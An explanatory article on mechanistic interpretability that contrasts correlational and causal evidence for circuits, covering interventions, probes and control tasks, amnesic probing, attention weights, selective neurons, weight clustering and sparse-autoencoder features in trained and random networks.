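# Correlational and causal evidence for circuits in neural networks

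## What a circuit is and what it means for it to cause a behaviour

A circuit is a small set of named parts of a neural network that researchers claim carries out one particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, while the rest of the network matters little for that behaviour. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network does by working out the computation inside it. Developers choose the architecture and training procedure, but training adjusts the millions or billions of numbers that determine the computation, and the result often works without anyone knowing how.

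Saying which parts of a network produce a behaviour is a causal claim, and it is easy to get wrong. A part may be active every time the behaviour occurs without contributing to the output. Removing a part that contributes a great deal may also leave the behaviour intact, because something else in the network does the same job.

### Components, the residual stream and circuits

Most work on circuits now concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. The list starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer then adds to it. Layers contain two kinds of component, attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over that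 position and the earlier ones, and brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. An MLP transforms each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. The numbers a component outputs on a given input are its activation.

Every component reads the running sum and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after L layers as

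r_L = r_0 + (A_1 + M_1) + (A_2 + M_2) + … + (A_L + M_L)

where r_0 is the initial encoding, A_k is the summed output of the attention heads in layer k, and M_k is the output of that layer's MLP. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step between layers.) At the end the network turns the stream at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

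Since everything passes through one sum, any component can in principle affect any component in a later layer. This makes the network a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output enters another's input. The graph is dense even in a small model. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. That gives 144 heads and 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, not counting the MLPs.

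In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph that is "responsible for some behavior". To test whether a subgraph is responsible, they knock out every component outside it, replacing each component's activation with a value that should carry no information about the task, and then read off the logits. The circuit is then a function from inputs to logits, like the full network, and the outputs of the two can differ.

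The definition leaves open what counts as a node. Wang and colleagues used attention heads. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) reviews the alternatives: a whole layer, an MLP, a single neuron, a group of neurons, or a direction in the activations of many neurons. Coarse units are few and quick to test, but each may do several jobs. Directions often match human concepts better, but researchers need an additional tool to find them.

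### The indirect object identification task

Many of the methods in this field have been tested on a behaviour called indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because this short rule gives researchers something definite to look for inside the model. They generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. A set of inputs like this, on which researchers define and test a behaviour, is called a task distribution.

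They scored the model by its logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it is positive when "Mary" is more probable. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, but the mean probability of the right name was only 49% because many other words can follow. In an experiment, a change that makes the model less likely to produce any name would lower the probability of "Mary" but might not change the logit difference. For this task, they proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads.

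### Three claims about a component

Suppose that a researcher notices an attention head whose output on IOI prompts tracks the right name. At least three different claims are available.

1. The head's activity goes with the behaviour: from its activation one can predict which name the model will give.
2. Changing the head's activation changes the behaviour.
3. On this prompt, the model would have failed to say "Mary" without the head.

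These correspond to the three levels of causal question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes: association, intervention and counterfactual. According to Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. So no amount of data about associations is enough, on its own, to determine what happens under an intervention. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021) gives a theorem that, roughly, data from one level almost never determine the answers at higher levels.

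The notation for an intervention is do(a = a'): set the activation a to the value a', and let the rest of the network run as usual. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define this formally by treating the network as a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from the others. An intervention swaps one variable's function for a constant. Everything upstream stays as it was, and everything downstream responds to the new value. The effect is then a subtraction. With m as the chosen score, for instance the logit difference, and x as the prompt, Mueller and colleagues measure

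effect = m(x) − m(x | do(a = a'))

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues for stating interpretability claims in causal terms, illustrates the levels with a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, refusal can be read from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute it. An earlier layer might influence both the activations and the refusal by separate routes. If setting the activations to a new value changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested, though it need not be *the* refusal mechanism and may not matter for new kinds of attack. The counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it complied with.

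Experimenters usually report the effect of an intervention as an average over many prompts, which may not reflect its effect on any one of them. If removing a head cut the mean logit difference on IOI from 3.56 to 1.78, the head might have supplied half the logit difference on every prompt, or all of it on half the prompts and none on the others.

Outside computing, the counterfactual level is mostly out of reach, because a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. With a neural network, an experimenter can run the same prompt twice, and Geiger and colleagues stress that researchers can measure and set every activation exactly, which nobody can do with brains, weather or economies. On this view, the counterfactual for a single prompt is just a rerun. Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable because they require a model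 of what stays fixed, and they list it as an open question when replacing an activation amounts to a true counterfactual. The disagreement looks smaller when the question is stated exactly. A rerun shows what this network would have output if this activation had taken a particular value. But what the network would have output "without the head", and even more so "without the concept of refusal", is undefined until someone decides what to put in its place.

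Papers in the field often blur these levels. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Some researchers use verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" loosely, so the count depends on how one reads such verbs, and Joshi and colleagues describe the gaps only as potential. The count concerns wording, so it doesn't show how many of the underlying findings are wrong.

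### A network with three hidden units

A small network shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. The input x is 0 or 1. Three units, h1, h2 and h3, each copy x. The output is 1 if h1 + h2 is at least 1, and 0 otherwise, so h3 does not affect it. The behaviour of interest is outputting 1 when x is 1.

| Run | x | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
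| No intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(h1 = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(h2 = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| do(h3 = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| do(h1 = 0, h2 = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| do(h1 = 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| do(h3 = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who only observes the network sees the first two rows, in which all three units correlate perfectly with the output. They can infer very little about the wiring from these rows, because 64 different rules for turning three 0-or-1 units into a 0-or-1 output fit both of them, including "copy h3 and ignore the rest". More observation does not help, since the network never produces any other combination of units unless someone intervenes.

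Intervening on h1 and h3 shows that only h1 affects the output. When x is 0, setting h1 to 1 changes the output to 1, but setting h3 to 1 does not. If x is 0 half the time, the output is 1 in every ordinary run where h3 is 1, but in only half the runs where an experimenter sets h3 to 1. Geiger and colleagues' formal test for direct causation gives the same result. Under this test, one variable directly affects another if changing the first changes the second under at least one setting of all the other variables. Changing h1 changes the output when h2 = 0, but there is no setting under which changing h3 does.

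Yet when x is 1, removing either h1 or h2 alone does not change the output. The output fails only when both are removed. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that one event causally depends on another if it would have happened with the other and would not have happened without it. Mueller and colleagues take this account as a starting point for interpretability. By this standard, the output depends on neither h1 nor h2 individually, although it does depend on the two together. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

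### Necessary and sufficient, and relative to what

A component or circuit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when an experimenter removes it. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when the experimenter replaces everything outside it. Barez and colleagues measure both as fractions of the full network's score. Necessity is the fraction lost when the circuit is removed, and sufficiency is the fraction kept when only the circuit remains. In the toy network, if removed units are set to 0 and the score is the output at x = 1, h1 and h2 each have necessity 0 and sufficiency 1 on their own. The pair scores 1 on both measures, and h3 alone scores 0 on both.

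Sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* by comparing an OR gate with an AND gate. The toy network is an OR gate, so h1 and h2 are each sufficient but not necessary. If the rule were instead that h1 + h2 must equal 2, the network would be an AND gate, and each unit would be necessary but not sufficient.

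More than one circuit can score highly on both measures. The set of all three units scores 1 on each, as the pair does, even though h3 does nothing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that adding a variable that does not contribute to the output leaves a circuit as faithful to the network as before. Even the whole network is a circuit for everything it does, so a claim that a circuit is small needs its own evidence. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit in practice is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

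Both verdicts also depend on three choices the experimenter makes. One is the replacement value, which may be zero, an average, or a value from another prompt. Zero is a natural choice in the toy network only because 0 means "off" there. If the experimenter instead replaces both h1 and h2 with their average over the two inputs, which is one half, they sum to 1 and the network still outputs 1. The pair then looks unnecessary in a test with x = 1.

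The task distribution matters just as much. Running the same experiment at x = 0 exposes the mistake, because the network now outputs 1 there too. If the researcher had used only prompts with x = 1, each unit's average would be 1, so replacement would change nothing and every unit would seem dispensable. Every IOI prompt repeats one of the names, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve the information that a name has been repeated, which helps with the task. Wang and colleagues therefore took their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude more generally that replacing activations identifies the components that process the difference between two sets of prompts, and does not support claims about behaviour on other prompts. For example, if the replacement comes from a sentence in which Mary, rather than John, does the buying, the right answer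 changes but a name is still repeated, so a head that signals only the repetition would look irrelevant.

The last choice is what to treat as one component. Neither h1 nor h2 is necessary on its own, but a single block made up of both is necessary. A block that contains h1 and h3 would be sufficient, and a researcher who tested only whole blocks could not tell that h3 contributed nothing.

### Correlated but unused, used but not necessary

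The activity of h3 predicts the output perfectly, but no intervention on h3 changes the output. The output does depend on h1 and h2, but neither is necessary on its own, so an experimenter who set the units to zero one at a time would conclude that none of the three mattered. This kind of redundancy also occurs in trained models. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found heads that take over copying the right name to the output when the heads that normally do it are knocked out.

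Intervening on single components addresses the first gap. Addressing the second requires intervening on sets of components, and the number of possible sets grows quickly with their size. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads but 10,296 pairs of heads, and the redundancy may involve more than two heads.

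## Evidence from observation: probes, attention patterns and selective neurons

Recording a network's activations on ordinary inputs takes little compute, and for years researchers relied on it to work out what the parts of a language model do. They trained classifiers on the activations, looked at which words an attention head gave weight to, and searched for neurons that respond to one kind of input. These methods yield the same kind of data as the first two rows of the toy network's table, which were not enough to distinguish h1 from h3.

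### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property of the input from a network's activations. To find out whether a layer carries the part of speech of each word, a researcher runs the model over sentences that people have already tagged, saves the layer's activation at every word, and trains the probe to predict the tag from the activation. The model itself stays unchanged. The researcher then scores the probe on new sentences. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, a linear probe computes

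ŷ = g(W h + b)

where h is the activation, W and b are the numbers learned in training, and g turns the resulting scores into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property W has a single row, which is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h extends along it. Some researchers use a small MLP instead, which can pick up properties that no weighted sum of the activations would reveal.

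If the probe does much better than always guessing the most common tag, the property is decodable from that layer. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of what neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers mean by "representation", distinguishes four things that people conflate: whether an internal state carries information, whether the information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it. For instance, the retina's output carries the identity of the object in view, but a linear readout can't recover that identity without much more processing. A linear probe tests whether information is present and in one kind of usable format, but not whether the system uses it.

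A probe's high accuracy can mislead in two ways. The probe itself may have learned which property goes with each word, using the activation only to identify the word. Or the activation may contain the property, but no later layer uses it.

### Control tasks for probes that memorise

An activation at the word "dog" usually makes it easy to tell that the word is "dog". A large enough probe can therefore learn a list of words and their tags, and score well even if the model has no notion of a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 part-of-speech tags, and the word kept that tag in every sentence. Since these tags are arbitrary, a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's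 selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe on its first layer tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and got 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units was about as accurate on the real tags (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. A linear probe on the second layer was slightly less accurate than the one on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from word identity being easier to decode from that layer.

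*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is a poor match for the real one. The control task always gives a word the same tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation, whereas in the real task a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had shown the opposite. Random labels may therefore fail to isolate the probe's own contribution for some kinds of probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) drops the subtraction and measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including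 the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorises a long list takes many bits to describe, so it scores badly without a separate control.

Researchers still use control tasks, now designed to test for the particular shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat this control. The average margin in AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

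Controls of this kind address only the first problem. A probe on the toy network's h3 would not need to memorise anything, but it would still be reading a unit that has no effect.

### Properties the model has no use for

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that their task doesn't require. They used natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They selected 69,652 training examples in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help a model tell the examples apart. They trained one model on these examples and another on the same amount of ordinary data, with mixed tenses, and then probed both models for tense.

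In one typical pair of models, the probe scored 82.8% on the model that didn't need tense for its task and 82.9% on the one that did, where chance was 50%. Much of this accuracy came from the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words), which both models had taken from earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal. In an artificial version of the task, a model only had to compare the first letters of two strings. A probe could be used to detect, well above chance, whether a string contained the letter "c", even when the experimenters had inserted that letter at random. Models with fewer hidden units retained less of this irrelevant information, so spare capacity may be part of the explanation.

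These were small recurrent models, and the result shows only that unneeded information can persist. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to remove the property and see what happens. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this for BERT, a language model that predicts words hidden from a sentence.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the activations of the model's last layer.
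2. Remove the directions that the classifier relies on. For a single direction w, this means replacing each activation h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left and remove its directions too. Repeat until a new classifier does no more than one point better than guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the part of the model that predicts words, and measure how often it is right.
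5. Do the same after removing an equal number of random directions, and compare the damage.

The random control matters because removing hundreds of directions of any kind harms a model. The table gives the results when BERT's input included the word it had to predict. BERT's accuracy was about 94% with nothing removed.

| Property | Commonest label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal (%) | Word accuracy, targeted removal (%) |
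|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity type | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Removing random directions lowered word accuracy by about 4 points, while removing the same number of part-of-speech directions lowered it by 32. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did not reduce accuracy. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could decode a property and how much removing it lowered accuracy, although six data points can only rule out a strong relationship.

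Elazar and colleagues also concluded that grammatical relations matter for word prediction, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Their procedure removed 738 directions from activations with 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. When the word to be predicted was hidden, accuracy was 4.67% after either removal. By their own rule, equal damage means there is no evidence that the model uses the property.

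A null result also needs careful interpretation. The finding that removing phrase boundaries did no harm applies only to the last layer. When the word was hidden, removing them from some middle layers lowered accuracy. The procedure also erases only what a linear classifier can find. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers recovered most of it, and their accuracy fell by only about 6 to 13 points. Barez and colleagues point out that redundancy can also hide the effect of erasing information. Amnesic probing nevertheless became a standard way to connect a probe to behaviour. Later work has added tests that replace the part of an activation that a probe reads with the corresponding part from another input.

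### Where decodability and influence come apart

More recently, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared probes with patching at every layer of a vision transformer. Patching copies an activation from one run into another. The model cuts an image into square patches, treats each as a token, and adds a class token that gathers information for the final prediction. Huang and Chang trained it to count from 1 to 10 black shapes on an empty background, and it reached 100% accuracy on new images.

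One experiment used an image with two shapes, A and B, and a copy with B erased. Copying the middle-layer activation at shape A from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though A was present in both images. Yet a linear probe could not accurately decode the count from shape tokens in those layers. In the final layers, the probe decoded the count from shape tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens' activations did not change the answer. For the class token, the count was over 90% decodable by the middle layers, but copying its activation changed the answer only in the final layers.

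Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention reads rough count information from the shapes in the middle layers and writes it to the class token, which has settled by the end. This fits the design of a standard vision transformer, which takes its prediction from the class token alone, so information that reaches the other tokens late has little or no route to the output. The middle-layer class token is harder to interpret. Copying a count into it may fail to change the prediction because later layers overwrite it with the correct count, which would not show that the original information was useless.

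When the experimenters took the rectangle's activation from an image with three shapes and put it into an image with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. This suggests that the influential tokens did not simply carry a hidden copy of the right count. The study covers only one model and 20 pairs of artificial images, but that is enough to refute a general rule that the most decodable tokens are the most influential.

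A related question is whether a probe's weights show what matters once an intervention has shown that the probe's direction affects the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) studied a direction that separates true from false statements in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model received factual statements with an instruction to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. Removing the whole direction from the activation at layer 20 flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the direction had some influence on the output.

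They then broke the activation down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites it as a sum of a few learned features from a large set, in this case 16,384. Each feature i has a fixed direction d_i and a strength f_i that depends on the input. The reading of a probe with direction w is then approximately

w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i)

To find the features behind the probe, Tiwari and colleagues ranked them by |w·d_i|, which measures how closely each feature aligns with the probe. Removing the 16 best-aligned features flipped only 6 to 7% of answers, about a third of the effect of removing the whole direction. They also ranked features by gradient, an estimate of how much a small change in each feature would change the model's preference for "True" over "False". Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 12.1% of answers, while removing 16 random features flipped under 1%. Removing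 the best-aligned features shifted the probe's output about three times as much as removing the features high on both lists, but flipped about half as many answers.

The formula suggests a reason. A feature contributes f_i times w·d_i, but the alignment ranking leaves out f_i, so a feature can rank high even if it is rarely active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their actual contribution to the probe's reading, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction. The study is therefore evidence against judging a feature's importance by the probe's weights, but much weaker evidence against using probes to find influential features. The gap also narrowed in a robustness check that chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing features on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers, against 8.5% for features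 that ranked high only on alignment. These results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

### Selective neurons

A neuron that responds strongly to one class of input, such as pictures of cats, and weakly to everything else looks like a cat detector. Researchers call such a neuron class-selective, which is unrelated to the selectivity of probes. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues tested whether these neurons matter more than others by ablating neurons one at a time, which means removing their output. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that networks with more class-selective neurons generalised no better to new data, or even worse, and that highly selective neurons seemed no more important than those with no clear preference.

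Later studies complicated this finding. Amjad and colleagues confirmed it for single neurons in 2018, but when they removed many neurons together, selectivity appeared mildly beneficial. Leavitt and Morcos attributed the difference to redundancy. In language models, Dalvi and colleagues found in 2019 that removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. The same year, Donnelly and Roegiest removed a well-known "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a product review was positive, and the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

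Ablation after training cannot show whether a network needed to develop selective neurons. In a separate study in 2020, Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. The networks performed about as well without selectivity, and sometimes better. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that researchers should study properties spread across many neurons. Much of the later work has shifted to such properties, including directions in activations and the features of sparse autoencoders.

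Their broader complaint was that many claims about neurons were almost impossible to falsify. One weak hypothesis they give is that if feature selectivity is important, feature-selective neurons should exist. Finding such neurons would satisfy this hypothesis even if the network didn't use them. A stronger version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It is paired with a rival hypothesis that if the network relies on a direction spread over many neurons, removing that direction should do more damage than removing any single neuron. An experiment could then favour either hypothesis or neither.

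### Attention weights

An attention pattern is even easier to mistake for a record of the information a model uses. If a head at the end of the IOI prompt gives most of its weight to "Mary", it may still be reading something other than the name, because earlier layers have mixed information from other words into that position. Later layers may also not use the head's output.

In 2019, researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mostly using recurrent networks with a single attention layer. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with other measures of how much each word mattered and found only a weak correlation. They could also often replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. They argued that if two incompatible patterns fit the same output, neither can be called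 the reason for it. Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, intervened more directly by setting weights to zero. Larger weights tended to matter more, but ranking words by weight was an unreliable guide to their importance, and zeroing the highest weights often left the model's decision unchanged.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each input after training, but training might be unable to produce a model with that collection of patterns. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, which was harder. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one. They found that fixed uniform weights worked as well as learned ones on some tasks, so attention could explain little on those tasks.

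The reply weakens the argument from alternative patterns, but it doesn't undermine the evidence from Serrano and Smith's ablations. Attention weights may often count as explanations if an explanation only has to be plausible to people. But a circuit claim is true only if changing what the head passes on changes the output. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still treat attention patterns alone as insufficient evidence of what information a model uses.

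### Proposing candidates and ruling out hypotheses

Observation takes much less compute than intervention. One pass over a set of prompts gives the activations of every component, while testing components by replacement takes at least one further run for each. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend probes for early screening and for suggesting hypotheses that interventions can then test. Probes can also answer some questions on their own, such as whether a model's activations reveal sensitive information about a person. If a probe can decode that information, anyone with access to the activations could extract it.

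There is less agreement about how much a failed probe can rule out. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can mean more than a positive one, and Elazar and colleagues write that a model cannot use information that a probe predicts no better than chance. Barez and colleagues, however, consider it a mistake to conclude from low accuracy that a property is not encoded. Logic supports a narrow version of the first view, because if an activation is statistically independent of a property across the task distribution, nothing downstream can obtain the property from that activation alone. But a failed linear probe shows only that a linear readout failed with the available training data.

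A successful probe can also refute hypotheses. If a linear probe with good controls decodes the answer at layer 3, that rules out the hypothesis that the answer first becomes available at layer 10. Similarly, a head that gives a word no attention weight on any prompt is not moving information directly from that word's position.

Researchers who use probe accuracy to choose which parts of a network to test can miss the parts that affect its output. In Huang and Chang's counting model, testing only the tokens with the highest probe accuracy would have meant starting with inert tokens in the final layers and missing the middle-layer tokens that changed the answer.

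## Evidence from structure: weights and features that look like circuits

Researchers also draw conclusions from how a network is organised. A group of neurons that connect mostly to one another looks like a module, and a feature that responds to one recognisable concept looks like a step in a computation. But networks that have learned nothing can also contain a good deal of structure, so researchers need to know how much would be there without learning before they infer a function from it.

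The usual check is to repeat the analysis on a network with the learning removed, for example by randomizing its weights. An early use of this check tested saliency maps, heatmaps meant to mark the parts of an image that decided a classifier's answer. As Leavitt and Morcos recount, Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that many saliency methods produced nearly identical maps after all the model's parameters were randomized. An edge detector, which doesn't use a model, often produced similar pictures. The maps looked sensible because people also find edges informative.

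### Groups of densely connected neurons

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules in the weights of image classifiers. They treated each network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of an edge. An algorithm then split the graph into 12 groups, and they scored the split by its normalised cut:

n-cut = Σ W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

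Here W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave group X_i, and vol(X_i) is the sum of the strengths of all edges at each of its neurons. A lower n-cut means the groups are more separate. The n-cut divided by 12 is the probability that a connection leads out of the chosen group, if we choose a group at random and then choose one of its neurons' connections in proportion to strength.

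They compared each trained network with untrained ones and with 50 copies of itself whose weights were shuffled at random within each layer. Shuffling matters because a network with a few large weights and many tiny ones splits easily no matter where the large ones are. The table shows some of the results. Dropout means switching off random neurons during training, pruning here means removing 90% of the weights, and an L1 penalty pushes weights towards zero.

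| Network and training | Untrained n-cut | Trained n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffled copies | Runs below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 10.2–10.4 | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, dropout and pruning | 10.2–10.4 | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, L1 penalty, no pruning | 10.2–10.4 | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits, dropout and pruning | 10.90–10.95 | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
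| VGG (a larger convolutional network), photographs, dropout and pruning | 8.45–8.63 | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The network with the L1 penalty shows why one control isn't enough. It was more clustered than an untrained network, but far less clustered than its own weights in random order. In contrast, six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were each more clustered than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

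Even in the networks that passed, the groups were strongly connected to each other. In the pruned digit network with dropout, about 70% of a group's connection strength linked it to other groups, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper using the same measure, described trained networks as still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

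Filan and colleagues also tested whether the clustering came from separate computations. They trained networks to add two side-by-side digits modulo 10, a task where processing each digit separately should help. Relative to their shuffles, these networks were more clustered than networks that saw the same digit class twice. If different groups handled different kinds of input, a network trained on both digits and line drawings should also have been more clustered than one trained on either alone, but its n-cut fell between theirs.

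Another experiment trained networks on images of pure noise with random labels. When there were too many images to memorise, training did not make the networks more clustered than their shuffles. When there were only 3,000, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised them, and each was more clustered than all of its shuffles, with n-cuts similar to those of networks trained on real digits. So the clustering comes from learning, not simply from running the training algorithm. But random labels have no meaningful sub-tasks, so passing the shuffle test doesn't show that each group does a job a person could name.

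Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the groups to find out what they do. They split each group by layer, set the weights into and out of its neurons to zero, and measured the drop in accuracy. For comparison, they did the same to 19 random sets of neurons of the same size in the same layer. Across five kinds of network and four ways of forming groups, unusually many groups ranked high for damage. The statistic for this ranged from 1.10 to 2.54, compared with 0.98 under chance. But the typical group did more damage than random neurons in only 7 of the 20 combinations of network and grouping method. Both results can hold if a few groups are crucial and many hardly matter.

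If a group specialised in recognising certain classes of object, removing it should have hurt those classes most. In all 20 combinations, removing a group spread the damage more evenly over classes, on average, than removing random neurons did. The groups did better on a different test, in which Hod and colleagues generated an image to excite a whole group at once and measured how strongly the group responded. For groups formed from neurons that tend to be active together, a strong response is partly a result of how the neurons were chosen. But groups formed from weights alone also beat random ones by a similar margin in the two ImageNet networks tested.

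Hod and colleagues consider this a positive result and propose using clustering to screen for groups worth studying. They acknowledge that it does not identify a group's sub-task. The results support that modest use, but they do not justify assuming that a cluster is an important circuit, because randomly chosen neurons were often at least as important.

### Readable features in untrained networks

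Many recent circuits use features as nodes instead of neurons or attention heads. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, and researchers often judge them by how easily a person or another model can describe them. In the usual automated scoring method, a language model reads the passages that most activate a feature and writes a description of it. A model then uses the description to predict which words activate the feature.

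Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In a further control, they replaced each word's embedding in the trained model with new random numbers every time the word appeared.

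In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control with random embeddings scored near chance. A randomised network predicts text very badly, so its features can't belong to a circuit for any learned language skill, yet many of them had descriptions that scored well. Some descriptions were also much more abstract than what the feature responded to. One feature in a fully randomised model was described as being about people or entities with authority over something. Its strongest examples were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and it activated only on the token "Stark" in each.

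A random network can produce such features because it can preserve sparse structure already present in its input. Suppose an input x is a mixture of a few active features out of many, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the same few features active. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks mainly preserve this sparse structure or also add to it.

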